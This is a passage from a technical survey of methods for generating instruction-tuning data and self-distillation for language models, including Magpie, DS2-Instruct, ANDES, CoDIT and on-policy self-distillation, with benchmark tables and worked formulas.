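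This approach avoids two of Self-Instruct's problems. The answers come from web pages, so they don't contain the model's own mistakes, although web pages have plenty of other mistakes. The answers are also long. The selected passages average 1,663 characters, compared with 1,072 for the responses in the human examples.

Without grading, adding more pairs did not improve the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, while adding highly graded pairs improved it steadily. The grader was mediocre, but even a weak filter can evidently more than double the share of good examples. In a test set of 250 pairs, 20% were good. The share rose to 44% among the pairs that the first grader selected, 52% among those that the second selected, and 88% among those that GPT-4 selected.

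The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval. LIMA and Guanaco are versions of LLaMA trained on small human-written sets.

| Model | Parameters | Human-written examples | All training examples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 65 billion | 1,000 | 1,000 | 62.7% |
| Guanaco | 65 billion | 9,000 | 9,000 | 71.8% |
| Humpback | 65 billion | 3,200 | 45,000 | 83.7% |

Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers, scored higher still, with 89.0% at 33 billion parameters. GPT-4 tends to rate long answers higher, which may have helped Humpback, though human raters gave broadly similar verdicts.

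Li and colleagues also compared how quickly the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA improved as they added each kind of data. Doubling the backtranslated data raised the win rate about three and a half times as much as doubling the Alpaca data. Adding more Flan V2 data made almost no difference, as expected given its short answers.

### Lists of topics and written principles

Seed-based generation tends to miss requests that a model should refuse or can't answer. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) deliberately added such requests in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*. Their method, Self-Align, generates instructions as Self-Instruct does, from the same number of seeds, then adds 20 hand-written types of difficult question, such as those that need legal expertise or knowledge of future events. The 65-billion-parameter base LLaMA model proposes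 topics for each type and writes instructions that combine the topic and the type.

People also wrote 16 principles for the answers, on matters such as ethics, candor and outdated knowledge, and five worked examples of applying them. With all of these in the prompt, LLaMA first writes a note on which principles apply and then the answer. In the following example, only the type and the topic come from the paper:

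| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Type of question, written by a person | Questions that require real-time information |
| Topic, written by LLaMA | Water |
| Instruction, written by LLaMA | How high is the Danube in Vienna this morning? |
| Note before answering | This needs a current measurement, which I don't have. The rules on candor and dated knowledge apply. |
| Response | I can't check today's level, but the regional water authority publishes it online. |

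The team then fine-tuned LLaMA on the instructions and responses alone, without the principles, examples and notes. The resulting model can therefore answer in the same way without 1,700 tokens of directions in every prompt. Its answers were often too brief, so the team finally prompted it to write at length and trained LLaMA on those longer answers. The procedure used fewer than 300 lines of human writing.

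Sun and colleagues called the final model Dromedary and used two tests to compare it with LLaMA trained on Alpaca's data. TruthfulQA tests whether models make true claims about the world. In HHH, the model has to choose the more helpful, honest or harmless of two answers.

| Model, all with 65 billion parameters | TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | HHH, correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, untuned | 53% | 77% |
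| LLaMA trained on Alpaca's data | 47% | 79% |
| Dromedary before the last stage | 57% | 85% |
| Dromedary | 61% | 83% |

Dromedary did better than Alpaca without using any text from a stronger model. It was still far behind the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, which reached 84% on TruthfulQA. These scores are for the whole procedure, so we can't tell how much the topic lists and the principles each contributed.

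### Requests sampled from a tuned model

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) generates instructions without seeds or topics. It gives Llama-3-Instruct, Meta's tuned chat model, only the marker that comes before a user's message. The model continues the text, and the most likely continuation is a user's request. The software stops when the model ends the message, then submits the request in the normal way to get a response. Repeating this with random sampling gives a different request each time.

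This method's success is a little surprising because developers usually mask the user's words during instruction tuning, so the tuning should not have taught the model to write them. Xu, Jiang and colleagues suspect that tuned models memorize something about the requests anyway, but have not confirmed it. Pretraining may partly explain the result, since base models are already good at producing questions.

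The team collected 4 million requests with responses from the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3-Instruct. Generating the two datasets took 206 and 614 GPU hours and required no payments for a commercial model. More than half of the requests from the larger model are for information, and others involve creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics. To get requests in a particular field or language, the team put a system message before the marker, such as one describing a mathematics assistant.

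To test the Magpie data, the researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3 on it. The resulting model beat the same base model trained on ShareGPT, WildChat or Evol-Instruct data on three tests of open-ended requests, including AlpacaEval 2, the successor to AlpacaEval. On AlpacaEval 2 it also beat Meta's own Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had fine-tuned on over 10 million examples and then trained further on preferences. Magpie still depends on Meta's work, because its data came from models that Meta had already tuned. But the results mean that anyone with the published models can recover much of what private training data put into them.

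### Domain tasks from keywords

General instructions are of limited use for training a model for finance or medicine. *DS2-Instruct* (Xu, Samia and Liu, 2026) generates specialized tasks from only a description of the target task, using a large tuned model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to generate all the text.

First, the model lists 50 keywords for the field. In each of 100 rounds, the software then gives it a random selection of the keywords so far and prompts it for five prerequisite concepts and five more advanced ones. Finally, the software retrieves related passages from a large text collection that includes Wikipedia and scientific papers, and the model extracts keywords it had missed.

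The software next combines each keyword with the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a 1956 classification of learning goals. The levels are remembering, understanding, applying, analyzing, evaluating and creating. For the keyword "satisfiability" in logic, the remembering level produced a request for its definition. For modus tollens, the rule that "if P then Q" and "not Q" together imply "not P", the applying level produced a question about whether a computer system is secure. The software also pairs keywords with each other, which can produce odd questions, such as one comparing the roles of "basic set operations" and "verified observation" in building an argument.

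Finally, the model answers each question five times. If at least three final answers agree, the software keeps the question with the majority answer. Otherwise, it drops the question. Disagreement often means that a question is unclear or too hard for the model, but this check can't catch a mistake that the model makes consistently. In a sample of 500 examples, one of the researchers judged 91% of the responses valid for grade-school mathematics and 95% for medical exam questions. For Self-Instruct, the share was 58%.

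The comparison with Self-Instruct used the same generator and 6,000 examples per task for both methods. The Self-Instruct version started from human-written questions in each field. The figures are averages over seven benchmarks in finance, medicine, science, logic and mathematics. Three of these averages differ slightly from the printed ones, which don't match the individual scores.

| Base model | Before fine-tuning | Self-Instruct | DS2-Instruct |
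|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 51.7 | 54.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.3 | 23.7 | 41.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.7 | 20.4 | 37.8 |

The answer format may account for much of the very large gains for Llama and Mistral. After training on the Self-Instruct data, Mistral scored 8% on GPQA, a four-option science test where guessing would give 25%. Many of its answers were probably in a form that the scoring did not accept. Qwen could already answer in the right form, so its three-point advantage is a better estimate of what the new method adds.

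DS2-Instruct's tasks are also more varied in wording. Its data for competition mathematics contains 1,630 different verb-noun combinations, compared with 68 for Self-Instruct. But its instructions are three times as long, which leaves more room for them.

### Data generation run by an agent

All of the methods so far follow a fixed script. An agent, meaning a language model that can run commands and act on the results, can instead look at the data it gets and change its next request. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) built ANDES, a tool for agents that train other models.

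The agent in their experiments used GLM-4.7, an open-weight Chinese model. Given a benchmark, it lists about six abilities that the benchmark requires and calls ANDES once for each, with a description and the number of examples it wants. ANDES then works as follows:

1. It picks topics from a tree of 72 topics, 394 themes and 1,182 scenarios. One branch runs from cybersecurity through preventing information leaks to specific preventive measures.
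2. GPT-4o rates how well each scenario suits the ability. Good matches become the setting for a question that exercises it, and poor matches mostly become general questions.
3. Topics that match well become more likely to appear again. When a topic has been used heavily, GPT-4o adds 36 new scenarios to it and sees its earlier additions so that it can avoid repeating them.
4. GPT-4o writes the question and the answer, criticizes the answer, and rewrites it. The software discards answers that would need too much repair.
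5. GPT-4o checks groups of 25 questions for the same reasoning in different settings and writes a report.

The agent reads the report, drops up to 20% of the examples and adjusts its next call. If most of the questions were about splitting a bill, for instance, it might request problems about speed or area.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues tested the system on PostTrainBench, in which an agent has ten hours and one GPU to improve a small base model on a given benchmark. The scores are averages over four base models and seven benchmarks.

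| Agent or model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base models, untuned | 7.5% |
| GLM-4.7 with the team's training tools, without ANDES | 21.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.6% |
| GLM-4.7 with the same tools and ANDES | 33.4% |
| The developers' own tuned versions of the base models | 51.1% |

The feedback accounted for a modest part of this gain. Removing it lowered the smallest base model's average from 30.4% to 26.8%. The rest is harder to attribute, because ANDES also supplies data written by GPT-4o, while the agents without ANDES mostly searched for existing datasets. The comparisons cover other agents and other data sources but not Self-Instruct, so a simple seed-based pipeline that used GPT-4o to write the data might have closed some of the gap.

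In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter base model on 10,000 examples aimed at five benchmarks at once. Its average score rose from 57.3 to 58.9, but nearly all of the improvement came from Gaokao, a set of Chinese university entrance questions, which rose by 14.3 points. The programming score fell by 4.8 points.

### Where the variety comes from

A model sampled many times with the same prompt tends to repeat itself, so every method needs a way to make it produce different requests. The table lists each method's source of variety and whether the data were self-generated in the experiments described.

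| Method | Main source of variety | Requests written by | Responses written by | Model trained | Self-generated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | Seeds | GPT-3 | GPT-3 | GPT-3 | Yes |
| Unnatural Instructions | Seeds and rewording | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | T5 | No |
| Evol-Instruct | Rewriting | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | LLaMA | No |
| Backtranslation | Human text | LLaMA | People | LLaMA | Requests only |
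| Self-Align | Seeds and topic lists | LLaMA | LLaMA | LLaMA | Yes |
| Magpie | The tuned model's own distribution of requests | Llama-3-Instruct | Llama-3-Instruct | Llama 3 base | Loosely, at most |
| DS2-Instruct | Keywords and levels of learning | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Smaller models | No |
| ANDES | A growing topic tree | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Smaller models | No |

Magpie is hard to classify as either self-generation or distillation. It calls its method self-synthesis, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3-Instruct does share its pretraining with the base model trained on its output. But Meta's private tuning data shaped what Llama-3-Instruct writes, so training the base model on that output is closer to distillation. The data from the 70-billion-parameter version are plainly teacher-generated.

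Most of the "No" entries result from the choice of generator rather than the method. A team could run Evol-Instruct's six prompts on the model it plans to train, if that model can follow them.

Each source of variety also has gaps. Humpback did badly on requests for unusual formats such as ASCII art, which are rare in ordinary web text. Topic lists cover only what their writers thought of, unless a model extends them, as in ANDES. Magpie's requests reflect what one tuned model tends to generate, so a developer who wants many requests of a rare kind has to ask for them in the system message.

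## Choosing who writes the responses

A developer with a set of requests still has to decide who writes the responses. Several experiments keep the requests fixed and change only the writer, which helps separate the effect of the responses from the effect of the tasks.

### Better answers to the same requests

When Wang, Kordi and colleagues had text-davinci-003 rewrite the responses in the Self-Instruct data, GPT-3 trained on the new responses scored ten percentage points higher in human ratings. Adding more of GPT-3's own examples barely helped beyond 16,000 instructions, so by then using a better model to write the responses improved results far more than adding data.

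Alpaca, which researchers at Stanford University released in 2023, went further. In their simplified version of the Self-Instruct pipeline, text-davinci-003 wrote the requests as well as the responses. A later dataset, GPT4-Alpaca, kept Alpaca's requests and replaced the responses with GPT-4's. Wang, Ivison and colleagues included both in their comparison of datasets on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA:

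| | Untuned LLaMA | Alpaca | GPT4-Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response, in tokens | | 64.6 | 161.8 |
| AlpacaEval | not tested | 21.9 | 63.1 |
| MMLU | 42.3 | 45.0 | 46.9 |
| Grade-school math | 14.5 | 9.5 | 16.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39.3 | 36.6 | 38.8 |
| HumanEval | 28.6 | 29.9 | 36.6 |
| TyDiQA | 43.2 | 31.1 | 23.5 |

The AlpacaEval win rate nearly tripled, but this probably exaggerates the improvement. GPT-4's responses are 2.5 times as long as Alpaca's, and the judge is also GPT-4, which tends to choose long responses and may favor its own style. The tests with fixed answers show smaller gains. MMLU rose by only 1.9 points, and the seven-point gain in mathematics amounts to 14 questions out of 200.

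The score on TyDiQA, the test in 11 languages, fell from 31.1 to 23.5. TyDiQA measures word overlap with a short reference answer, so a correct answer inside a long explanation loses points. Two other datasets with long responses, Open Assistant and ShareGPT, also lowered the score, while Flan V2, which has short answers, raised it. LLaMA may have become wordier without losing much of its ability in other languages.

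### The strongest model is not always the best teacher

GPT-4 beat text-davinci-003 as a writer of responses, but the strongest available model isn't always the best choice. In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had 20 models from seven families respond to sets of 100,000 requests. They then fine-tuned five base models, with 1.5 billion to 4 billion parameters, on the responses. They scored each fine-tuned model by averaging its win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. GPT-4 models judged both benchmarks.

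In five of the model families, fine-tuning on a larger model's responses gave worse results than fine-tuning on a smaller one's. Responses from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 worked better than those from the 27-billion-parameter version for almost every base model, and responses from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 worked better than those from the 405-billion-parameter version. Size alone did not make responses worse, since Qwen2.5-72B and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 were the two best response writers overall.

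GPT-4 did badly. These are the scores of one 4-billion-parameter base model, Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B, after training on different writers' answers to the same mixed set of requests:

| Writer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16.2 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 14.9 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 8.9 |
| GPT-4 | 5.7 |

Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 lost because its answers were shorter, which the judges rate lower. Only one of the two tests corrects for length, so the table probably understates how useful GPT-4's answers were. The choice of model mattered much more than the choice among one model's answers. When the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 answered each request five times, training on the answers that a reward model scored highest gave 13.9, and training on randomly sampled answers gave 13.8.

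Their explanation for the failures of larger models is compatibility: a small model may be unable to learn from a response that is excellent but too far from anything it would write. They combine compatibility with quality in a compatibility-adjusted reward (CAR):

$$\text{CAR} = \frac{r}{1+\beta L}$$

Here $r$ is the average score that a reward model gives the responses, $L$ is their average loss under the base model before any tuning, and $\beta$ sets how much the loss matters. Xu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 3. With three invented writers:

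| Writer | Reward | Loss | CAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large model with excellent answers | 10 | 0.9 | 2.70 |
| A medium model with good answers | 9 | 0.6 | 3.21 |
| A model that gives trivial answers | 2 | 0.2 | 1.25 |

The medium model wins because its answers are nearly as good and much more probable under the base model. (The formula works only if the average reward is positive. With a negative reward, a higher loss would improve the result.)

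CAR predicts the ranking of writers well. Its average rank correlation with the measured results was 0.889, where 1 is a perfect match. But the same reward model without the compatibility term reached 0.871, and a different reward model only 0.566. Most of CAR's success therefore comes from a good reward model, and the evidence that compatibility explains the ranking is fairly weak. The experiments also cover only general requests, so the result may not hold for mathematics or other difficult reasoning.

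### Exaggerating what tuning changed

Another option is to keep the teacher and change how it picks its words. Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, start from the idea that a tuned model's response mixes knowledge from pretraining with habits from later training, and that only the habits are useful to a student. Their method, CoDIT, runs the tuned teacher and its own base version side by side and scores each possible next token $v$ by the difference:

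$$s(v) = \log p_{\text{tuned}}(v) - \log p_{\text{base}}(v)$$

The software picks the token with the highest score. Without a further rule it would often pick something odd that the base model considers almost impossible, so a token is eligible only if its probability under the tuned model is at least a set fraction of that model's top probability. Here is an invented choice of first word for an answer about saving water, with the fraction set to 0.1:

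| Token | Tuned model | Base model | Score | Eligible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.22 | Yes |
| Here | 0.35 | 0.05 | 1.95 | Yes |
| Aha | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 4.61 | No, below 0.04 |

Ordinary decoding would most likely begin with "In", while CoDIT begins with "Here", which tuning made seven times as probable.

The team generated responses to 250,333 requests from real chatbot conversations and tested three teachers with three students each. Compared with the teachers' ordinary responses, CoDIT raised the scores of all nine pairs by an average of 3.6 points on WildBench, which is made from real user conversations. It also raised every raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2, but one pair's length-corrected win rate fell from 47.9% to 44.1%. On the much smaller MT-Bench, four of the nine pairs did slightly worse.

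A separate model graded CoDIT's responses about as highly as the ordinary ones. Training on the best of five ordinary responses, as picked by that model, raised WildBench scores by only 1.3 points on average. CoDIT's gain evidently doesn't come from better answers in the usual sense, and Ichinose and colleagues attribute it to a clearer example of how a tuned model responds.

This fits poorly with the idea that students learn best from text to which they already assign high probability. In one of the nine pairs, the tuned Qwen3-8B was the teacher for its own base version, so CoDIT favored words to which the student assigned relatively low probability. The student still gained three points on WildBench. Examples may be worth learning from because they are moderately unfamiliar.

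### Why a model's own text changes it less

Similarity between writer and student seems to help in some cases. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, the base version of Gemma-2-2B learned best from responses written by its own tuned version, ahead of those from every larger writer. This has little practical use, because a developer who has the tuned version doesn't need to make it again. But it raises the question of why a model's own text should be good training data.

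The choice of writer matters partly because SFT changes a model more when the training text is improbable to it. A language model computes a raw score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities. If a training token has probability $p$, SFT pushes its score up with a strength of $1-p$, which is 0.05 for a token with a probability of 0.95 and 0.98 for one with a probability of 0.02. Text that the model might well have written itself therefore changes it only slightly. Another writer's text contains more improbable tokens, including many that are only a matter of style, and the larger changes they cause can damage abilities unrelated to the task, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

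Training on one's own text has an obvious limit, however. Suppose a model samples answers $y$ to a request $x$ at random and then trains on all of them, with the same prompt and no selection. On average the pushes cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = 0$$

A model learns from training answers only if they differ from what it would write by default. A filter or extra information in the prompt can make them differ. Self-Instruct used a filter and included solved seed tasks in the prompt.

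### On-policy self-distillation step by step

Self-Instruct saved GPT-3's responses in a file before training started. Several groups proposed a different arrangement in early 2026, on-policy self-distillation, in which the model keeps writing new text while it trains. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the model as it currently is. The same model plays two roles. As the student it gets only the request, and as the teacher it also gets a hint, such as a worked solution or an error message. Each round has four steps:

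1. The student writes a response without the hint.
2. The software builds a second prompt that contains both the request and the hint.
3. The teacher goes through the student's response and computes, at each position, the probability of every possible next token. It doesn't write a response of its own.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's at every position. The next round uses the updated student.

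*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Qwen3-8B's function returned `list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback was "Don't include n." With the feedback in its prompt, the model gave a much lower probability to the part that adds one and hardly changed its probabilities elsewhere. The training signal was therefore concentrated on the mistake, although nobody had supplied a corrected program.

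The loss that Hübotter and colleagues use is:

$$L = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $c$ is the hint, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the student's response before position $t$, and $\pi$ stands for the model's probabilities. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when two sets of probabilities match, as they do where the hint makes no difference, and grows as they become more different. Suppose that after "n" the student gives "+" a probability of 0.9 and ")" a probability of 0.1, while the teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence at that position is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15.

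The loss updates only the student, because a teacher also trained to match the student would learn to ignore the hint. The teacher is often a slowly updated average of recent versions of the student, which makes training more stable.

A simpler use of the same hints is to have the model write answers with them, save the answers, and run ordinary SFT:

| | SFT on saved outputs | On-policy self-distillation |
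|---|---|---|
| Writer of the training text | The model with the hint, before training | The model without the hint, during training |
| Target at each position | The one token in the file | Probabilities for all tokens |
| The student's own mistakes | Mostly absent from the training text | Present, with the teacher's probabilities for what should follow |
| Cost | One round of writing | New writing at every training step |

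If a model trained only on saved outputs makes a mistake early in an answer, it has to continue from text unlike its training data. On-policy training gives it practice continuing from its own mistakes.

### Learning and forgetting

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, first checked whether a model makes a good teacher when its prompt includes a demonstration. On a task of choosing the right software tool for a request, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of examples without demonstrations and 100% when given one for each example. They read 50 of the teacher's answers and found valid reasoning in all of them, so the teacher wasn't just copying the result.

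The teacher also stayed fairly close to the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model after SFT on the demonstrations. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on three skills in turn, the self-distilled model kept the earlier skills, while the SFT model lost each skill once training on the next began. But this comparison changes both the training method and the source of the text, since the SFT model learned from experts' text and the self-distilled model from its own.

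Hübotter and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems. They gave Qwen3-8B feedback in its prompt, had it write solutions, and ran SFT on the successful ones, so the training text in both methods came from the same model. They also tested GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that gives each whole response a single reward. The last column averages the scores on four tests unrelated to the training.

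| Training | Coding | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 43.5 |
| SFT on saved outputs | 42.7 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 41.8 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 48.8 | 42.4 |

On-policy training beat SFT on saved outputs by 6.1 points and caused about half as much forgetting. It also needed only half as many generated responses for the same number of steps, because the teacher doesn't generate any. The team appears to have trained and tested on the same 131 coding problems, with only half of the automatic checks visible during training, so the coding score doesn't measure performance on new problems.

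Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, came closer to finding the cause. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions and measured forgetting on six general tests, including IFEval, which checks whether a response follows exact formatting instructions.

| Training | Chemistry | Six general tests | IFEval alone |
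|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 66.0 | 72.9 |
| SFT on the teacher's outputs | 65.0 | 59.3 | 47.0 |
| Same outputs, with the teacher's full probabilities | 65.3 | 59.3 | 48.4 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 71.0 | 61.5 | 49.5 |
| Mixed writing | 73.5 | 64.6 | 66.8 |

Who writes the training text seems to matter more here than how detailed the targets are. Replacing single-token targets with the teacher's full probabilities made almost no difference when the text stayed the same. Having the student write the text raised the chemistry score by nearly six points and reduced forgetting from 6.6 points to 4.5.

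Most of the remaining decline is on IFEval, where on-policy training did nearly as badly as SFT. A model trained on one kind of question may keep its general knowledge and still get worse at following unusual instructions. The amount of forgetting also depends on the model. With Qwen3-4B, the same team found little difference between methods because none of them caused much forgetting.

In the "mixed writing" row, the student writes by default, but the teacher picks the next token wherever their probabilities differ strongly. In purely on-policy text, once the student has begun a generic or mistaken response, even a teacher with the hint can often do little but continue it sensibly. On science questions, the average training signal in the first quarter of a response was 3.3 times that in the last quarter. Letting the teacher choose a few tokens keeps the hint useful. Across three tasks, mixed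 writing used 38% to 69% fewer training tokens than on-policy writing, with accuracy at most 1.4 points lower or slightly higher.

Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, propose a mathematical explanation for why hints cause less forgetting. They represent reasoning as a walk through a network of intermediate conclusions, with many easy steps and a few difficult ones. A hint gives only the difficult steps, so self-distillation changes the model's choices only there. SFT copies a complete path, so it changes the choice at every step, including easy steps where other tasks require a different choice. In this account, both methods can learn a single task about equally well, but SFT can then overwrite what the model learned for earlier tasks.

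This result depends heavily on its assumptions. Uemura and Suzuki assume that related tasks conflict only at the easy steps, which are the ones self-distillation leaves alone. They also assume that the pretrained model already gives every difficult step a small chance. Self-distillation can't reinforce a necessary step that the model never takes.

### When self-distillation does worse

Other experiments from 2026 found that on-policy self-distillation learns less than plain SFT. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained four models on tool use and three groups of science questions, using the method of Shenfeld and colleagues and two alternatives. Their own method, gold-conditioned distillation, trains on the reference answer's text, as SFT does, but takes its target probabilities from a teacher with that answer in its prompt. The averages over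 the four tasks were:

| Model | Untuned | SFT | On-policy self-distillation | Gold-conditioned distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 46.6 | 68.9 | 63.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 53.9 | 71.9 | 63.5 | 73.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.0 | 70.5 | 41.4 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 58.5 | 71.2 | 69.0 | 72.6 |

(The printed on-policy average for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct is 66.4, but its four scores average 63.7.)

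Llama ended below its untuned score, which suggests a problem in training rather than a general limit of the method. Zhu and colleagues used the same learning schedule and number of passes for all three methods, but on-policy training may need different settings. Still, SFT had the higher average with all four models, so its disadvantage in the other studies is not universal.

The gap was much larger for new facts. Three models initially answered at most 1.5% of questions about news from after their pretraining correctly. SFT raised this to between 35.5% and 48.3%, and on-policy self-distillation to between 5.8% and 10.3%. Self-distillation caused less forgetting, but only because the models had learned so little. Zhu and colleagues point out that a student with no knowledge of an event usually starts its answer wrongly, so the teacher has to score the continuation of a wrong answer. Gold-conditioned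 distillation avoids this by using the correct text, and reached 38.0% to 45.8%.

Talaei and colleagues nevertheless used on-policy training to teach Qwen3-4B recent facts from Wikipedia articles. Training on the teacher's outputs reached 78% accuracy much sooner, but on-policy training had higher final accuracy. The difference may lie in the hint or the amount of training. Their teacher had source material in its prompt, which can help with many possible answers, while a reference answer helps little once the student has started writing about something else.

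Showing a model a correct solution while it writes training data can also teach it a bad habit. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran SFT on each of two sets of 800 correct solutions to mathematics problems, both written by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model wrote one set unaided, in about 12,000 tokens per solution, and the other with a correct solution already in its prompt, in about 2,000.

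| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 92.2 |
| SFT on unaided solutions | 51.0 | 40.0 | 90.9 |
| SFT on solutions written with a hint | 20.2 | 12.7 | 65.5 |

Training a model on one of two sets of its own correct answers cut its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, by more than half. The model had been given the solutions when it wrote that set, so it didn't need to express doubt. In a related comparison, responses contained an average of 182.5 words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" when the model wrote them unaided, but only 8.8 when the full solution was in the prompt. When a model has no hint, expressing doubt gives it a chance to catch errors. The two sets also differ greatly in length, so this test alone can't show that the expressions of doubt caused the difference in scores.

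On-policy training didn't remove the problem. When the hints were full solutions, it lowered the same model's AIME 2024 score by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. Hints that contained only the final write-up, without the reasoning before it, did less harm. Kim and colleagues think confident, short reasoning works when the training tasks are narrow and the test resembles them, but fails on varied or unfamiliar problems. This may explain why self-distillation worked in chemistry, where Hübotter and colleagues found that it made one model's responses more accurate than GRPO's and up to 11 times shorter.

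### Where the hint's information comes from

If the hint is empty and the teacher has the same parameters as the student, their probabilities match and the loss is zero. A model can't learn a new fact from itself alone, so new information has to come from the hint or from whatever selects the training examples.

| Work | Hint | Origin of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | A demonstration | Experts' answers |
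| Hübotter and colleagues | Error messages and the model's own successful attempts | A program that runs the code |
| Talaei and colleagues, for new facts | Source material | Documents the model hadn't trained on |
| Zhu and colleagues | The reference answer | An existing dataset |

A model that learns from its own successful attempts still relies on a test to identify them. In the coding experiments, error messages and successful attempts each helped, and using both gave a higher score (48.3) than error messages alone (39.9) or successful attempts alone (42.6).

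*On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) removes even these outside sources. Its method closely resembles Self-Instruct but starts from a model that is already instruction-tuned. Given only topic names such as "Abstract Algebra", Gemma 4 writes a question, its reasoning and an answer. The software keeps the question if the model reaches the same answer again in a fresh prompt and after a paraphrase, unless the current student always gets it right. The teacher then receives the reasoning and answer as a hint.

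To test what difference this makes, Sick and colleagues also used the same generated answers as ordinary SFT targets. Without a thinking stage before the answer, the smaller of two Gemma models scored 37.5% on MMLU initially, 38.3% after SFT and 47.7% after self-distillation. The comparison somewhat favors self-distillation, because they evaluated its averaged teacher, and averaging alone can improve a model. Even without a hint, their method reached 40.6%.

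Using the answer as a hint also limited the damage from errors. With the filters off, the team replaced three-quarters of the answers with wrong ones. SFT fell from 38.8% to 33.1%, below the original model's score, while self-distillation fell only from 42.7% to 40.8%. SFT trains the model to copy the wrong answers, but a teacher with a wrong answer in its prompt can still give more weight to what it learned in pretraining.

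The gain on MMLU doesn't mean that Gemma learned new facts. With thinking turned on, it already scored 69.9% before this training, and self-distillation raised that score by only 1.2 points. Sick and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only strengthen existing knowledge, and that its filters can't catch an error the model makes every time.

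## How much data, how good and how varied

A training set can be good in four separate ways: it can have many examples, correct responses, difficult requests, or diverse examples that differ from one another. A set of ten thousand correctly answered sums like 12 + 35 is large and accurate, but the sums are easy and almost identical. Experiments often change several of these properties at once, and many papers call the combination "quality".

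### Measuring diversity

One way to measure diversity of wording is to take a reference collection and see how much of its phrasing also appears in the new data. Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, a study of model-written YouTube comments, use a measure of this kind:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{g \in R \cap S} f(g)}{\sum_{g \in R} f(g)}$$

Here $R$ is the set of short word sequences in the reference collection, $S$ is the set in the new data, and $f(g)$ is how often sequence $g$ occurs in the reference. Suppose the reference contains "write a poem", "write a letter" and "fix my code". Together they contain six two-word sequences, counting "write a" twice. New data containing "write a poem" and "write a story" covers three of the six ("write a" twice and "a poem" once), so $C$ is 0.5.

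The second measure uses embeddings, which represent meaning as numbers. The cosine of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. For $n$ texts with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$, the average dissimilarity is:

$$D = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \big(1 - \max(0, \cos(e_i, e_j))\big)$$

Suppose a dataset has three requests, one for a poem about the sea, one for verses about the ocean, and one for help with a spreadsheet. If the cosine is 0.9 between the two poetry requests, and 0.2 and 0.1 between each of those and the spreadsheet request, the dissimilarities are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and their mean, $D$, is 0.6.

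High dissimilarity is not always good, because a set full of nonsense can also be very dissimilar. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, therefore compare the new data with a reference set and compute two scores. For sets of equal size:

$$\text{fidelity} = e^{-a/\kappa}, \qquad \text{diversity} = e^{-(b-a)/\kappa}$$

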